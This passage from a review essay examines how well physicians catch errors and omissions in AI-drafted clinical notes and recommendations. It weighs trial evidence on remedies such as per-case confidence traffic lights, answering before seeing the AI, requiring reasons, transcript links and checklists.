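The main problem with the 18% figure is that it counts only omissions that physicians noticed and reported. A physician who reports that a draft leaves out a patient's weight loss will probably add it before signing. The figure may therefore exclude most of the omissions that remain in signed notes.

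In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who compared AI summaries with their sources found about half the omissions. If the UC Davis physicians also noticed half, we can guess that about 36% of drafts actually had an omission.

| Assumption | Drafts with an omission | Signed notes that keep one |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians reported every omission | 18% | 12% to 13.5% |
| Physicians reported half of them | 36% | 24% to 27% |
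| Only serious omissions count, and physicians reported all of them | 2% | 1.3% to 1.5% |

The catch rate from the message simulation is also a poor match for these notes, because the omissions there were failures to recognise an emergency. At UC Davis, physicians gave 28 of the 64 omissions the lowest harm rating above zero. Doctors might catch fewer such minor omissions, or might leave some facts out on purpose. But they had met the patients, which should help them notice what was missing.

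The calculation treats each faulty draft as having one omission. If a draft has two, and the doctor has a one-in-three chance of catching each, the chance that at least one survives is 89% (1 − 1/9), not 67%. If every faulty draft had two omissions, 16% of signed notes would keep at least one, instead of 12%.

Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show that AI scribes make records worse, because doctors also leave things out of notes they write themselves. Few studies count errors in both kinds of note. Fox and colleagues cite one whose authors had ties to the vendor. It reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes on the same visits.

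## Tests of ways to improve review

A doctor can miss an error in a draft because she expects the software to be right, because she hasn't thought about the case for herself, or because she is looking at the wrong part of the text. Each cause suggests a different remedy. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, and the results are less encouraging than this reasoning would suggest.

### Telling doctors how far to trust each suggestion

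In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues followed their trial of planted errors with a preprint on a possible remedy. Seventy-two physicians assessed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could ignore. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had some training in using AI, though such training had not been enough to protect physicians in the earlier trial from the planted errors.

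The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues whenever they opened the advice. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was an accuracy rating for that particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three language models from different families rated each recommendation, and the average decided the colour. The plan that Qazi and colleagues registered set these rules:

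- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, so all three models had to be fully confident. Physicians still saw a standard warning.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, which gives a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 94% average 98%, which gives only an orange one.

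Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9; *p* = 0.016). The graders didn't know which group had written the answers. This is good evidence that the cues helped in these conditions, though the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

The two trials scored answers differently, so comparing this result with the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial doesn't show that the cues recovered about half the loss. The top diagnosis earned up to two points in the earlier trial and up to 18 in the new one, according to the registration as copied by Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials. A plausible alternative earned one point in both. Correcting a wrong top diagnosis therefore raised the score much more in the new trial.

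The 7.6 points are also an average over sound and flawed recommendations. The abstract doesn't give separate figures, so the effect could be quite different for each.

| Effect on the three sound cases | Effect on the three flawed cases |
|---|---|
| Gain of 7.6 points | Gain of 7.6 points |
| No effect | Gain of 15.2 points |
| Loss of 5 points | Gain of 20.2 points |

The last row is plausible because a red or orange light on sound advice could persuade a physician to reject it. The first row could occur if green lights also gave physicians confidence in good advice. The registered plan includes comparing the effect across colours, which would help to distinguish these cases. The study had no group without AI, so even a large gain on flawed cases wouldn't show that these physicians did better than they would have alone.

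The trial tested the two cues together, so either could have produced the benefit. Other research favours the rating for each case. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) had 272 participants, not necessarily clinicians, and compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but showing how it had done on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Like the rating, this information is specific to the case, but it comes from past performance rather than the opinions of three other models.

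### When the light is green and the advice is wrong

The traffic light can warn a doctor only if at least one of the rating models flags the advice. Models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake, and then none of the three will flag the advice.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that 540 of the 900 sound ones get a green light. Each rating model gives full confidence to a wrong recommendation 20% of the time. If the models err independently, all three give full confidence to a wrong recommendation only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so about one of the 100 gets a green light. If all three instead give full confidence to the same 25 wrong recommendations and err independently on the other 75, about 26 get a green light. About one in 22 green-lit recommendations is then wrong, compared with one in almost 700 when all the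 errors are independent.

A doctor could do worse on those 26 cases than she would without the light, since green gives her a reason to stop checking. If a red or orange light improves performance on a flawed case by 15 points and a false green reduces it by 12, the light still helps on average as long as fewer than 56% of errors get a green light (15/27). But patients whose notes or diagnoses contain errors that the models share would be worse off.

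Planted errors probably make the light look better than it would in a clinic. The plan named Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the rating models, so one of the three was due to rate advice based on its own. If researchers change GPT-5.1's sound recommendation into a wrong one, GPT-5.1 has already reached a different conclusion and should rate the altered version poorly. When it makes a mistake unprompted, it may well rate that mistake highly. (The finished trial could have used other models.)

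To measure the danger, researchers could show some physicians flawed advice with a green light and others the same advice without one. They should also use errors that models really make, including some that several models share.

### Writing down a diagnosis first

A doctor who commits to her own diagnosis before she sees the software's has something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) applied this kind of remedy to AI advice, using "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps at the moment of decision that make people think analytically. A later paper, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), reports that such steps reduced over-reliance more than AI explanations did, but that people rated the most effective ones lowest.

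The same may be true in medicine. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes research in which even physicians deferred more to AI recommendations when they saw them first. But Everett and colleagues' trial found no clear advantage for either order, and Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who answered first often kept their wrong answers.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving their own answer first helps reviewers when the AI is failing. The 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students and only 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and half gave their own answer first and could then revise it. Everyone learned at the start that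 the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

Answering first brought no overall benefit. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When the AI was always wrong, participants who answered before seeing its answer got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. This difference could be due to chance. With 24 people per group and such variable scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it.

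In the group that answered first, final answers were less accurate than first answers once the AI became unreliable, so participants had abandoned some correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, although the accuracy of those answers stayed roughly stable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The study didn't vary that figure, so this is a guess, but it is a reason for caution about displaying benchmark accuracy to doctors.

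Only six of the 48 participants reported that the system had become less reliable, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound came from a different recording than the audio. This mismatch should have been another clue, but it also means that nobody can separate its effect from the effect of the wrong advice.

A yes-or-no judgement about a sound is a hard test for this remedy, because a participant who disagrees with the AI can replay the recording but has no other facts to consult. The doctor with the chest pain patient could ask about stairs or order a heart tracing, and she would know to do so if the AI's suggestion differed from an answer she had written down.

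Other studies confirm that an independent judgement offers only partial protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 420 primary care physicians read a patient scenario and recorded a first assessment. They were more likely to change their decision when the AI's recommendation differed from their assessment, particularly if it recommended treatment. Physicians can therefore still change their answer after committing to one, but this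 result doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) uses two measures that would help in testing remedies. The stability rate is the share of correct first diagnoses that the doctor keeps, and the inefficacy rate is the share of wrong ones that she keeps. A remedy works if it raises the stability rate without raising the inefficacy rate by as much. A doctor who never changes her diagnosis scores 100% on both, so if a study reports only how well doctors resist bad advice, readers could mistake stubbornness for good judgement.

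Confidence can change even when the diagnosis doesn't. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. They might therefore feel surer of a reading without having looked at the image again.

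Answering first also takes time. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge this but don't say how much. If it took 40 seconds per patient, a doctor who saw 25 patients would spend about 17 minutes a day on it. Hospitals would have to weigh that time against an accuracy benefit that nobody has yet shown convincingly.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's suggestion may have other benefits. Regular practice at unaided judgement might limit any loss of skill from using AI. Sánchez cites a study in which endoscopists' unaided detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely, though a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. Patients may also prefer that physicians judge first. In the vignette experiments of *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic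 AI disappeared when the physician formed an independent view before consulting it.

If a clinic adopts this workflow, it should keep the doctor's answer out of the prompt. Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's wrong reasoning can lead the model to make the same mistake, in which case the doctor would not be getting an independent opinion.

### Asking for a reason

A system could instead make the doctor give a reason before she accepts a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes earlier research in which asking people why a suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced over-reliance. People also found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. This research is about AI use in general, so it can't show whether a busy clinician would think seriously about the question.

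The wording of the software's question probably matters a great deal. If the software suggests muscle strain and asks the doctor why she agrees, she can type "sore breastbone after lifting", perhaps copying the software's own explanation. She has then only gathered support for a diagnosis she already favours. If the software instead asks what she would expect to find in angina, and whether she has checked for it, she may ask the patient whether climbing stairs brings on the pain, and the answer could change her mind.

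Which choice requires the extra step also matters. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a simulation for testing such designs before psychologists use them. In the simulation, adding a confirmation step to overrides increased acceptance of the AI's advice and added little time. These results depend on how the simulation represents clinicians, but it is plausible that people are more likely to accept advice, good or bad, when rejecting it takes extra work. Requiring a reason only for acceptance could instead increase under-reliance.

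The rule adds work mostly in cases that don't need it. If 90 of 100 suggestions are right, a doctor who follows it writes at least 90 unnecessary justifications to guard against ten errors. She could give reasons only when her own diagnosis differs from the software's, which is close to Sánchez's proposal that clinicians form hypotheses first and verify any disagreement. But this would miss errors that she and the software share. In the Madrid trial, doctors who couldn't see the assistant's wrong suggestion still reached the same wrong diagnosis in 40% of consultations, and they wouldn't have had to give reasons in those cases.

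### Links, fact lists and highlighting in draft notes

Doctors need help comparing a draft note with the visit. One aid is a link from each sentence of the draft to the part of the transcript that supports it. If a draft includes "denies breathlessness" but nobody asked about breathing, the doctor can follow the link and find no such exchange.

She can't check for omissions this way, because a missing sentence has no link. She could check every link in the chest pain note, find each statement well supported, and still sign it without noticing that the father's heart attack is missing. Links also don't reveal errors in the transcript. If the speech recognition software transcribed "46" as "76", the note and the transcript would both be wrong, and only the recording would show the error.

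Checking links also takes time. At ten seconds per sentence, a 30-sentence note would take five minutes, so most doctors will presumably check only the sentences they already doubt. Links are therefore more useful for settling doubts than for raising them, and a fluent draft may not raise any.

Finding omissions requires starting from the visit and checking what the note leaves out. Software could mark every part of the transcript that the note doesn't use, but this would flag the talk about parking and the weather as well as the father's heart attack. A list of the clinically important facts is shorter and easier to use. Sánchez notes that working memory holds only about four items at once, so a doctor can't keep a whole consultation in mind while she reads. With a list beside the note, she can look for one fact at a time.

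If software makes the list and checks the note against it, a doctor may be too confident that an unflagged note is complete, much as she might trust a false green light. The four-step fact-listing system described earlier flagged about a quarter of notes with an omission and 2.7% of sound ones. If one note in ten has an omission, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of an omission only from 10% to about 8%.

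A simpler list would contain what any note about chest pain should cover, such as family history and the effect of exertion. A heading that reads "Family history: not recorded" shows the doctor what is missing. It might also remind her of a question she never asked, which comparing the note with the transcript could not do. But a fixed list can't include every important remark a patient might make, and she may fill in a long one without thinking.

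Highlighting passages that the software rates as uncertain can help clinicians catch a misheard drug dose, but it can't mark omitted facts, and it misses errors in text the software rates as certain. It could also make clinicians pay less attention to the rest of the note. When the British screening readers described earlier used AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had failed to flag than when they read alone. Reading a note isn't the same as reading a mammogram, but a study of highlighting should count the errors clinicians miss in unhighlighted text as well as those they catch in highlighted text.

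Better interfaces may not save much time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports in 24 cases. Only one minor concern arose, yet the physicians felt they had to check everything because they were responsible for patient safety. The paper concludes that interface design can't overcome this pressure, which is a broad claim to base on 24 cases. It also treats complete review as a problem to solve, and recommends features such as approving whole sections at once. That might save time, but doctors who do this seem even less likely to notice when something is missing from a section.

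A vendor may truthfully advertise that every sentence in its notes links to the transcript, but this does not show how the links affect errors. To show that, the vendor would have to plant errors in drafts, give the links to a random half of the reviewers, and compare the two groups' catch rates, mistaken corrections and time spent. It should report omissions and commissions separately, because a large gain on commissions could hide no gain on omissions. Few vendors supply such evidence, as Biro, Pines and colleagues complained.

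### Reflection, checklists and teaching about bias

Doctors tried similar remedies before AI could draft notes. *To Trust or to Think* divides them into two types. Educational strategies teach doctors about common errors in the hope that they will recognise them later. Forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, act while the doctor is making the decision. The paper cites two studies as evidence that forcing functions improve diagnostic accuracy more than education does.

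Sánchez is less optimistic in a more recent review, which reports that interventions aimed only at reducing bias have had inconsistent benefits and that research doesn't support the common belief that slower thinking would prevent most errors. As described earlier, Norman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about teaching doctors to recognise biases.

These accounts are compatible if a prompt's content matters as well as its timing. A checklist that puts angina and pulmonary embolism beside muscle strain gives the doctor specific alternatives when she needs them, while a reminder to beware of anchoring does not. This would also explain the mixed results of checklists and reflection, since their value depends on what the doctor already knows and what the prompt adds.

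Teaching about AI may face the same difficulty as teaching about bias. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with a chatbot exercise. Practice on a case at least requires students to do more than remember a warning. But to show a lasting benefit, researchers would have to compare how often trained and untrained students catch planted errors months later, without a recent reminder that AI can be wrong.

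Checklists might work better for notes than they have for diagnosis. A doctor who fails to think of angina may lack the knowledge, and a prompt to reflect won't supply it. But when a draft note omits a patient's father's heart attack, the doctor has already heard about it and probably knows why it matters, so the words "family history" on a checklist may be enough to remind her.
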